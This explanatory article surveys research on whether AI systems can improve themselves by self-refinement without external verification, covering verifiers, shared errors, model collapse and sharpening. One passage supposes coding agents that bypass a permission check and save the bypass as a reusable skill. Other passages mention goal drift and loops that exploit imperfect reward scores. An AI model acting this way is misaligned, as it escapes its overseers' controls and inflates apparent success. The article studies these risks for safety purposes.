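# Whether AI systems can reliably improve themselves by self-refinement without external verification

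## What self-refinement is and what would count as a reliable gain

In self-refinement, an AI system produces something, evaluates it and revises it, one or more times. Most current examples rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to write text. The same model can write a draft, criticize it, and write a new draft that responds to the criticism. Some systems also train the model on the results, or rewrite the software around it, to improve performance on later tasks.

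Human writers and engineers also revise their own work, but they usually get outside feedback, such as a program crash, a reader's objection or a failed experiment. An AI system can revise in a closed loop, where the only signal of quality comes from the model itself or from a judge built from the same model. Researchers disagree about whether closed loops produce reliable gains, partly because they define "gain" and "outside help" differently.

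Whether AI systems can reliably improve themselves without external verification matters for catastrophic risk because it affects how fast AI could advance. A system that can do this needs only computing time, while one that needs new data or experiments has to wait for them. Faster progress would leave people less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour. The answer also affects whether a system keeps its intended goals as it improves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how successive updates could shift an agent's priorities away from the intended ones, although the experiments it reviews do not yet establish that this happens.

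### The loop and its parts

Every loop of this kind has a generator, which produces the work, an evaluator, which judges it, and an update, which changes something in response. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is whatever the loop changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, selects and applies changes. The improver carries a round number too, because in some systems it changes along with everything else.

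Self-Refine, a 2023 algorithm, is the standard simple case of self-refinement. It uses one model and three prompts (texts given to the model as input).

1. The model receives a task, such as asking a colleague for a document by email, and writes a draft: "Send me the data ASAP."
2. The same model receives the task and the draft, with instructions to criticise. It might write that the tone is abrupt and that the message needs a greeting.
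3. The same model receives the task, the draft and the criticism, and writes a new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with the earlier drafts and criticisms still in the prompt, until the criticism finds nothing left to fix or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

The evaluator here is the same model as the generator, given different instructions. No colleague reads the email, so the loop has no information about whether the email works. If the model also decides when to stop, it can stop before revising anything, without anyone noticing. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) ran a related method called Reflexion on a small model. The model judged its first answers correct on every question, so it never revised any of them.

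### Where an improvement is kept

When a model refines an email, it improves that email but is itself unchanged when it writes the next one. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends".

An improvement lasts longer if it goes into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. In a method called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, the system keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer, and the model then trains on what remains. The gain is now part of the model, and it can show up on problems that the model has never met. (STaR needs to know the correct answers, so it isn't a closed loop.)

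The third place is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. A coding agent that works out how to run a project's tests and saves the instructions in a notes file has improved its scaffold without changing its weights. Some agents even edit their own control code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse.

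Mistakes last as long as improvements do. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and retains nothing, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work. A model trained on that work may also pick up the habit.

### From bounded refinement to recursive self-improvement

A lasting gain is recursive only if the model also becomes better at producing the next improvement. A model that trains on its own solutions can improve itself at mathematics without meeting this condition. Chen and colleagues' survey centers on a related distinction. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, with nothing fixed outside the loop to constrain it. Nearly all the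 work they survey is bounded.

Self-Refine fits neither description well, because its evaluator is fixed but not external. Closed-loop training fits them even less well if the model being trained is also the evaluator, because every update then changes the evaluator.

The open-ended version is the older idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and discard bad rules. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's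 writings on "seed AI", from 2001 onwards, with the requirement that self-improvement expand the capacity to improve.

Schmidhuber (2003) worked out the strictest form in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function (a formula for expected future success). The searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code includes the option of searching further, so a rewrite has to beat whatever the machine might have found later. Once it has the proof, the machine makes the switch, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

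To keep its guarantee, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem ensures that some true statements about such a system have no proof within it, and limits on time and memory prevent the machine from finding many other proofs. Its proofs are also only as reliable as the axioms its designers supply. Today's language-model loops retain self-modification but don't require proof, and what they use instead varies enormously in quality.

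### What counts as an outside check

External verification is a check whose verdict depends on something other than the model's own outputs and weights. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by how far a loop can trust them:

1. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false theorem. It can still prove the wrong theorem if someone has stated the problem badly.
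2. Program execution, tests and benchmarks. Confident prose cannot talk a crashing program into running. But a program can pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried.
3. Judges, meaning models that score work after training or simply on instruction. They agree with human raters about 80% of the time, and they have known biases, for instance toward longer answers. A loop that optimises hard against such a score eventually raises the score while the work gets worse.
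4. The model's own confidence, or the agreement among its own answers. These signals cost least and are the easiest to game.

Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the feedback signal is strongest, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Stronger signals also apply to fewer tasks. For example, a model can attach a confidence to any output, including an essay, which a proof checker can't evaluate.

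Being trustworthy is different from being independent, however, so several common setups are hard to classify. A judge trained on human ratings adds outside information, but only what the raters supplied before the loop began. A second copy of the model adds none. Even when instructed to act as a strict reviewer, the copy has the same weights, so it tends to share the first copy's errors. A model from a different developer is external by the definition above, but it may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar text.

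Majority voting, in which the system samples several answers and takes the most common, also uses no external verification. It works when the wrong answers vary enough that the right one is still the most common, but it fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

Tests that a model writes for its own code are only partly external verification. Running them provides an external check on whether the code passes, but the model decides what results the tests expect. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, without exception. It will write a calendar function that gives 1900 a 29th of February and a test that expects that date, so the test will pass even though 1900 was not a leap year.

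A fixed benchmark, a standard set of problems with known answers, is an external check when a self-refinement loop first uses it. But each time the system uses the score to choose between two versions of itself, it fits itself a little more closely to those particular problems, and after enough rounds a rising score may reflect little else. A loop can also seem to have no external check while relying on a perfect one. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which reported gains from self-correction frequently depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising.

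### What a reliable gain requires

A reliable gain should hold on tasks that weren't used to produce it. If an agent tunes a scaffold on fifty programming problems, some of the changes may help only on those fifty.

It should also beat the simplest use of the same computing power. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model: one draft, three criticisms and three revisions. If the final answer is better than the draft, criticism may have helped, or seven calls may simply be better than one. Mirzaei therefore compares each method with a majority vote among independent attempts that uses the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words), counting every token the model generates, including the criticisms. For each question, Mirzaei drew a pool of 16 answers and took votes among subsets of different sizes, which gives a curve of accuracy against tokens generated. A method is worthwhile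 only if its accuracy is above that curve. None of the methods Mirzaei tried was reliably above it, though the tests used mathematics problems and models far smaller than the current best. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop, reports matching or beating a 20-answer vote on most of its benchmarks with a fraction of the tokens.

Voting is also a closed-loop method, so comparing self-refinement with it tests whether revision adds anything, not whether closed-loop methods do. Voting also works only when separate answers can match. Two drafts of an email won't, so for tasks like that the fair comparison is to write several drafts and pick one, which again requires a judge.

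Finally, the gain should last through further rounds of refinement. A loop can improve an answer in round one and spoil it in round four. Reporting only the best round hides this, and using test scores to choose that round is another outside check.

Claims of recursive improvement need a further comparison, because a better system is not necessarily better at making improvements. Liu and colleagues describe the right design: start the old and the revised improver from the same system, give them equal budgets, and measure what each achieves independently of both. Few projects have done this. In a test of a system called MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver added 7.2 points in the second term and 26.2 over five terms, while the original added 4.9 and 20.7. Both improvers' gains shrank from term to term, and the matched budgets left out the resources used to revise the improver, which favors the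 revised one. A similar test of AIDE², with three runs for each improver, ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, a difference too small to show which was better. Both systems took feedback from their environment, so neither result is evidence about closed loops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, across the wider literature, some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

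### New ability and better use of existing ability

A system that passes all of these tests may only have become more consistent at what it could already do some of the time, without learning anything new.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is

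pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With one success in four attempts, pass@1 is 1/4, pass@2 is 1/2 and pass@4 is 1. Training has made better use of existing ability if both the old and the new model can solve a problem and the new one has the higher pass@1. It has added ability if the new model solves a problem that the old one fails at any number of attempts.

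*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example of the former. Before reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, a small model got 29 school arithmetic problems wrong when it took the most likely next word at every step. After the training, it solved them. But when the researchers let the original model try each problem 64 times, it also solved all 29 at least once.

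Evidence of new ability is weaker. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to search a small text collection, rewarding it for matching known correct answers, and gave the old and new versions 64 attempts at each problem. Out of 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the new version solved five that the old one never did and failed to solve one that the old one did. But on mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each version solved three that the other never did, so a difference of a few problems can happen by luck.

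This definition is hard to apply because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts almost any model would eventually write almost any answer. In practice, the boundary of a model's ability depends on how many attempts the experimenter can run, and the distinction becomes one of degree. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) therefore sets out a scale. At one end, training makes the model's usual behaviour more consistent. Further along, it makes rare but reachable behaviour more common, then finds solutions by changing how the model searches. At the far end are problems that need new information, new tools or a new way of learning.

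Better use of existing ability can still make a model much more useful, for example by raising its chance of a correct proof from one in a thousand to one in two. But pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of 64 answers is right, and a model working alone can use that right answer only if it can tell which one it is.

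## The case that a loop without outside checks cannot be relied on

Sceptics doubt that a model on its own can tell its right answers from its wrong ones often enough to improve itself. Their broadest argument comes from information theory and applies to any closed loop, however capable the model.

### What a closed loop cannot find out

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let G be some fact about the world, or the goal that the designers have in mind. Let W be the model's weights and Y everything the model writes. If the outputs depend on G only through the weights, then

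I(G;Y) ≤ I(G;W)

The data-processing inequality implies that the outputs Y can't contain more information about G than the weights W do. Training on the outputs doesn't add any, because weights computed from W and Y still depend on G only through W.

Suppose a chemist is about to test whether a new compound dissolves in water. Both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and the best prediction obtainable from the model's weights is right 75% of the time. The weights then hold about 0.19 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. The model can write a thousand arguments for each side, criticise them and train on those it judges best, but its predictions will never be right more than 75% of the time. Running the test gives the loop information that doesn't come from the weights, and even a yes-or-no result can provide as much as one bit.

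The same limit applies when G is a goal, such as writing an email that suits a particular colleague.

The inequality doesn't prevent a model from working out the consequences of what it already knows. For example, arithmetic fixes whether a given large number is prime, so in information theory there is no uncertainty about it. Both sides of the inequality are therefore zero, however much the model discovers by calculating.

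The best reply to the sceptics starts from the limits on a learner's computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence at once, whereas real learners have to compute them. They define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and show that computation can increase it. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes the related hypothesis that language models contain "hidden knowledge" they cannot easily access.

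This reply refutes the claim that a closed loop can never gain anything. But AlphaZero had an outside check throughout, because the rules of the game determined who won.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, reports two small experiments that illustrate both sides. The task was to predict sequences of 0s and 1s produced by hidden programs. In one experiment, the learner saw 16 bits and predicted the next 64. A search through ever longer candidate programs reached 75% accuracy with no new data, while a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits reached 54%. (The search had help, because its candidates came from the same families as the hidden programs.)

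In the other experiment, loops started with eight bits and ran for 14 rounds. A loop that filled in each new bit with its own best guess ended at 54% accuracy, about where it started. A loop that received the true value of one randomly chosen bit per round reached 99%. Both loops agreed with all the evidence they had accepted, so checking for internal consistency would not have shown that one of them was failing.

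### Errors that the generator and the judge share

Working out consequences helps only if the model can reject the wrong ones. In a loop without outside checks, the judge comes from the same model that made the mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what a second opinion is worth. Suppose two judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

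p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims get past both. If their errors are identical, 10% still do, because the second judge catches nothing that the first missed.

A model can also be worse at correcting its own mistakes than someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own answer and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake appeared to be the model's own. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes would recover from about 28% of its own.

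But Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the gap, so the models often could have corrected themselves but didn't. Tsui attributes this to training data that rarely shows people correcting themselves. Training data for reasoning models contains many such corrections, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem in current systems. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes addressing the problem by having the model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer looks like its own.

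Changing the session or the wording can help only with errors that the model is able to recognise. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the errors they missed may have been ones they didn't know enough to recognise.

Using a different model as the judge is of limited help, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same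 trend. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they used another method to read the models' internal judgements.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This judge overrated weaker models, because it shared some of their errors, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked them wrong on questions where its own answers were wrong. In a self-refinement loop with a fixed judge of this kind, a generator that became better than its judge would lose marks for the answers on which it had improved. The best reply is that a judge may recognise a good solution it could never have found, since judging needn't involve answering the question again. This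 method of marking can't detect that ability.

### Rewarding confident mistakes

Shared errors do more harm when the model trains on its own judgments. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning in which a model samples several answers to a question, scores them itself, and becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. The score is often based on whether an answer matches the majority.

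Suppose that out of 16 answers, ten give the same wrong result, four give the right one, and two give something else. The majority rule rewards all ten wrong answers and none of the right ones, so it misjudges 14 of the 16. Training then makes the wrong result more common in the next vote. If the majority had been right, the rule would have made no errors. The reward is therefore least accurate where the model is confidently wrong.

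To find out which kinds of error matter most, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic and deliberately corrupted the correct rewards. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Tying the rewards more closely to the model's own current answers helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with different sources of reward and tested it on six benchmarks:

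| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model's verdict as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Pooled answers of two copies | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Training on the majority vote raised average accuracy, so self-reward can help. But using the model as a judge cut accuracy roughly in half, and without known answers, nobody could have told from inside the loop whether accuracy was rising or falling.

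The last row shows Tan and colleagues' own remedy, which trains two copies of the model on different questions, pools their answers, and trusts the majority less when confidence is low. It comes close to the result of training with correct answers without using any, which makes it a serious response to the diagnosis. But it relies on the two copies making different mistakes, and an error that both make confidently still earns a reward. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts also ended below its starting point, as it did with every reward that didn't use known answers.

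### Training on a model's own outputs

A model can also deteriorate when it learns to imitate its own outputs, with no judge involved. Chen and colleagues trace this concern to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues about models trained repeatedly on the outputs of earlier models. The models first lost the rare cases in the original data, and then much of their variety. Researchers call this model collapse.

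A Gaussian, or bell curve, shows how it happens. Take a "model" that consists only of a mean and a variance. It generates 100 numbers, and the next model is the Gaussian that makes those 100 numbers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The numbers always lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the new variance comes out too small, by 1% on average. After 500 generations the expected variance, as a fraction of the original, is

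(1 − 1/100)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7%. The mean wanders too, because each sample's average is slightly off. By generation 500 it typically lies about one original standard deviation from where it started. The result is a narrow curve in the wrong place, so the model is both more certain and less accurate.

A standard correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, removes the 1% bias but doesn't prevent collapse. The average variance over many runs then stays constant only because the variance grows very large in a few of them. In the median run, the variance still falls to about 0.6% of the original.

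Keeping the original data does prevent collapse. Suppose the first model fits 100 real measurements, each later model fits those measurements plus all the numbers generated so far, and every model generates 100 new numbers. The expected loss of variance is about 1/100 in the first generation, 1/400 in the second, 1/900 in the third, and so on. The total stays below 2% however long the process runs. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in its experiments, where models collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data but not when it was added to the real data.

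A loop can avoid collapse without improving, though. In the Gaussian example, the first model already extracted all the information in the 100 measurements about the mean and variance, and later generations only add noise. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, adding fresh real data at every round, but that data is outside information.

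The stronger reply is that practical loops rarely train on all of their outputs. They select some and discard the rest, and a system that trains only on its better work can improve. Whether it does depends on how well the judge identifies that work.

### When the outside share shrinks towards zero

Zenil turns the concern about collapse into a theorem about systems that become steadily more autonomous. Let P be the distribution of real data, Qₜ the distribution of the model's outputs at round t, and αₜ the share of the training signal that comes from outside. The next model trains on the mixture

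P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

by matching it as closely as possible. Zenil measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that ordinary language-model training reduces. "Outside" is broad here and includes fresh data, feedback from an environment, simulations and outputs that an external verifier has approved.

The theorem says that if αₜ tends to zero, the model loses variety and drifts. The drift is easiest to see in the mean, where μₜ is the model's mean, μ_P the true one and ξₜ the error that round t introduces:

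μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + ξₜ

While αₜ stays above a fixed positive level, each round pulls the mean back towards the truth. As αₜ approaches zero, this pull disappears and the errors add up like the steps of a random walk.

The argument for collapse depends on the assumptions that the model imitates its outputs without selecting among them, that it learns from a finite sample, and that each round brings new error of the same typical size. The last assumption matters more than Zenil's summary suggests. In the Gaussian example with accumulating data, the real measurements make up half of the total, then a third, then a quarter, so their share also tends to zero. Yet the model doesn't collapse, because the growing pool of data makes each round's error smaller. A vanishing share of outside data is therefore not enough to cause collapse.

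Other criticism concerns how people use the result. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* objects to headlines announcing that AI cannot improve itself, and calls the result "a theorem about a system nobody is building". Zenil agrees that the scope is limited, and the paper states that it doesn't cover systems with fixed rules, external objectives or a lasting supply of outside signal.

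The critic goes slightly too far, because researchers do build closed loops, including the self-rewarding ones Tan and colleagues tested. But those loops select among their outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. Zenil argues that they will fail anyway, because a learned judge would also degrade and a fixed, imperfect score would encourage the model to exploit it. This argument is plausible but isn't part of the proof. Tan and colleagues' results support it for some rewards and count against it for others, at least over the length of training they tried.

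### Pairing a model with a sound verifier

Many sceptics accept that language models are useful inside a loop and object only to letting them have the final word. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, is a leading proponent of this view. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes dividing the work as follows:

1. The language model suggests a plan, such as an order in which to move a set of blocks.
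2. A verifier checks every step against an explicit description of what each action requires and changes.
3. If a step is impossible, the verifier reports the fault, and the system puts that report into the model's next prompt.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the budget runs out.

A sound verifier never accepts an invalid plan, however unreliable the model is. A weak model only makes the loop slower or leaves it without an answer. In a loop without outside checks, a weak judge can approve a bad plan, and later rounds may build on it.

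*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) extends the argument to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When problems had no solution, o1 often produced incoherent plans anyway, and adding a verifier improved its results on the hardest tests. Models have advanced much since then, so o1's failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The argument for a verifier doesn't depend on those failures, because even a model that is right 99% of the time can't certify which of its answers are wrong.

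The main objection, as with proof checkers, is that few tasks come with such a verifier, and its guarantee is only as good as the action descriptions someone has written for it.

An outside signal also helps only if the system responds to it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and cites a test in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The human researchers who graded the agents reported that they stuck with approaches that had clearly failed. These agents could run experiments, so the test is evidence about how well they used feedback rather than what happens without it.

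None of these arguments limits improvement that people direct or experiments inform. Chen and colleagues say that every impossibility result in their survey is compatible with AI systems that keep improving while humans choose the goals. A system that writes code, runs it and learns from the crashes gets new information with every run. The sceptical case therefore gives little reason to expect slow progress in fields where such checks are easy to run, including programming, which AI research depends on. It also does not settle how many checks a loop needs. Chen and colleagues list the minimum amount of outside signal that sustains improvement as an open problem, and nobody has yet measured it.

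## The case that a model can judge its own work

A model's judgments of its own answers can be useful without being reliable. If it is more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one, the answers it accepts will be better on average than its answers overall, and it can keep those or train on them. The case for self-refinement without external verification therefore starts from the modest claim that models judge answers somewhat better than they produce them.

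### Why checking can be easier than producing

Solving a sudoku can take a long search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Most computer scientists believe that for many problems, finding a solution is unavoidably much harder than checking one, though nobody has proved it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this a computational gap. They also describe a factual gap, between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, and an aesthetic gap, between writing well and recognising good writing.

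To see how a gap arises between confirming facts and stating them, researchers trained eight small models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. Later training on other facts eroded this knowledge, and the ability to state the facts faded faster than the ability to confirm them.

Larger models show the same pattern on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

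But the experimenters supplied those wrong scores. A model that checks its own work has to catch mistakes it found plausible enough to write. Its judgments can also be out of date. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their small models on a new answer to a question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a generation-verification gap that can be measured on a model's own answers:

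gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the judge, and J(f) is the average true quality of f's answers. The judge gives each answer a score û_g, the function w turns the score into a weight, and f[w(û_g)] is the generator with its answers reweighted by those weights. If the judge only accepts or rejects answers, w is 1 or 0, and the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In a closed loop, f and g are the same model. Calculating J requires the correct answers, so the gap can't be measured from inside the loop.

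Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 300 right and 700 wrong, then judges them itself and accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 240 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so 63% of the accepted answers are right, which is 33 percentage points higher than the original 30%. The model has to write about 2.6 answers for each one it accepts.

A second, equally accurate judge can raise accuracy if we keep only the answers that both judges accept. If their errors are independent, 192 right answers and 28 wrong ones remain, and accuracy rises from 63% to 87%. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, 216 right answers and 84 wrong ones remain, and accuracy is 72%. If their errors are identical, the same 380 answers remain and accuracy stays at 63%.

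When one model is prompted to judge answers in different ways, the errors may only partly overlap. Song and colleagues tried three methods: measuring the probability of the word "Correct", asking for reasoning followed by a verdict, and asking for reasoning followed by a score out of ten. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba, each method alone added between 2.1 and 2.5 points of accuracy. Keeping only the answers that passed all three added 3.65 points.

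The example also assumes that the model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. If it always solved three questions in ten and always failed the other seven, the judge could discard questions but couldn't improve any of the answers.

The gap depends heavily on the model and the task. On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found that the smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one. The relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used in training when they used the more dependable judging methods. This trend favours closed loops, since current models are far larger than any in the test.

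The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. The smaller versions gained essentially nothing on these puzzles, and no version gained as much as one point on trivia questions.

The trivia result seems to conflict with GPT 5.4's performance on basketball scores, but there the judge didn't have to reject its own mistakes. Davidson and colleagues also found a gap between stating and recognising facts mainly when a model had half learned them. With too little training data it could do neither, and with plenty it could do both.

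### Sharpening

A model that recognises better answers than it usually writes can generate fifty and keep the best, but it then has to generate fifty answers to every question. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* analyses a way to do this work in advance, by training the model on the answers it keeps so that it produces similar ones at the first attempt. The paper calls this sharpening. It adds no outside information to the weights, but the model needs less computation to use the information already there.

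The theory uses the simplest possible judge, which is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. A model may rarely write its most probable answer, because it works one word at a time. Suppose it starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with "B" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Each answer that starts with "A" has a probability of 6%, while the one that starts with "B" has 40%. Choosing the most likely word at every step leads to "A" and misses the most probable answer. Drawing ten answers and keeping the one with the highest total probability finds the "B" answer more than 99% of the time.

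For each prompt x, let y*(x) be the answer that the original model considers most probable. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

Pr[π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

where the outer probability is over prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the trained model gives the original model's favourite answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

How much work this takes depends on coverage, the chance that the original model π produces the favourite answer at all. The paper measures it by

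C = average over prompts of 1/π(y*(x) | x)

so a higher C means poorer coverage. If the favourite always has a probability of 5%, C is 20, and fifty draws miss it about 8% of the time. If the probability is one in a million, fifty draws almost never find it.

The main guarantee covers a method that draws N answers to each of n prompts, keeps the most probable answer to each, and trains on those. If N = N* · log(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 − ρ,

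share of prompts left unsharpened ≲ (1/δ) · log(|Π|/ρ)/n + C/N*

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce and ≲ hides a constant factor. Using more prompts shrinks the term with n, and drawing more answers per prompt shrinks the term with N*. The theorem assumes that some model in Π can reproduce the distribution of the kept answers.

The paper also proves that any method that can only draw answers and read their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of draws proportional to C. A reinforcement-learning variant that deliberately explores unusual answers can need far fewer draws, but only when the set of possible models has extra mathematical structure.

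None of this guarantees that the most probable answer is right. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, study the case where sharpening raises every answer's probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales:

π_α(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^α

Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning with its own log-probability as the reward, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution is a sharpened distribution proportional to π(y | x)^α, where π is the original model. If that model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, setting α = 2 raises the probability of the wrong answer to 69%. Sharpening improves true quality when quality covaries positively with log π(y | x) under the sharpened distribution, meaning that more probable answers also tend to be better.

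*Self-Improvement in Language Models* found that correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones for every combination of model and task on which it compared them. Training Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of fifty answers gave it 19% higher accuracy on competition mathematics than the original model had when it chose the most probable next word at every step. On school arithmetic, the improvement was only 2%. These figures come from the best point in each training run, which a system without external verification couldn't have identified by accuracy.

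Judging answers by their probability also favours short ones, because every extra word lowers an answer's total probability. In some tests, the method chose short answers that skipped useful reasoning, and accuracy fell. More elaborate ways of judging may avoid this. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trains a reasoning model on solutions that the model has checked itself, using only unlabelled questions in mathematics, science and coding, and reports further improvement in a model that had already been trained extensively.

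Sharpening can also reduce the coverage that later rounds need. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models before and after post-training. The earlier versions were much less accurate on a single attempt, but they often solved more tasks given many attempts. Post-training had pushed tasks towards being either always solved or never solved. The study covers post-training in general, but Song and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in self-improvement loops, where the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

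### Schaul's conditions for a closed system

Sharpening can only move a model towards answers it already favours. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues for something larger, that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has:

- feedback that is informative and stays aligned with what an outside observer wants;
- broad enough coverage of the situations that the observer cares about;
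- enough capacity, meaning memory and computing power.

The observer can measure the agent's performance but can't send anything back into the system. The agent therefore has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul treats capacity as a temporary constraint and coverage as difficult but achievable. Feedback is harder, because reinforcement learning uses the scores to correct the agent's behaviour and has no way to correct errors in the scoring.

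Schaul's example is a system that invents and proves mathematical statements, earning a reward for each new proof, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture then unproven. A proof checker inside the system checks each proof. Schaul's definition allows the checker, although it is external verification. Schaul acknowledges that the example avoids most of the feedback problem.

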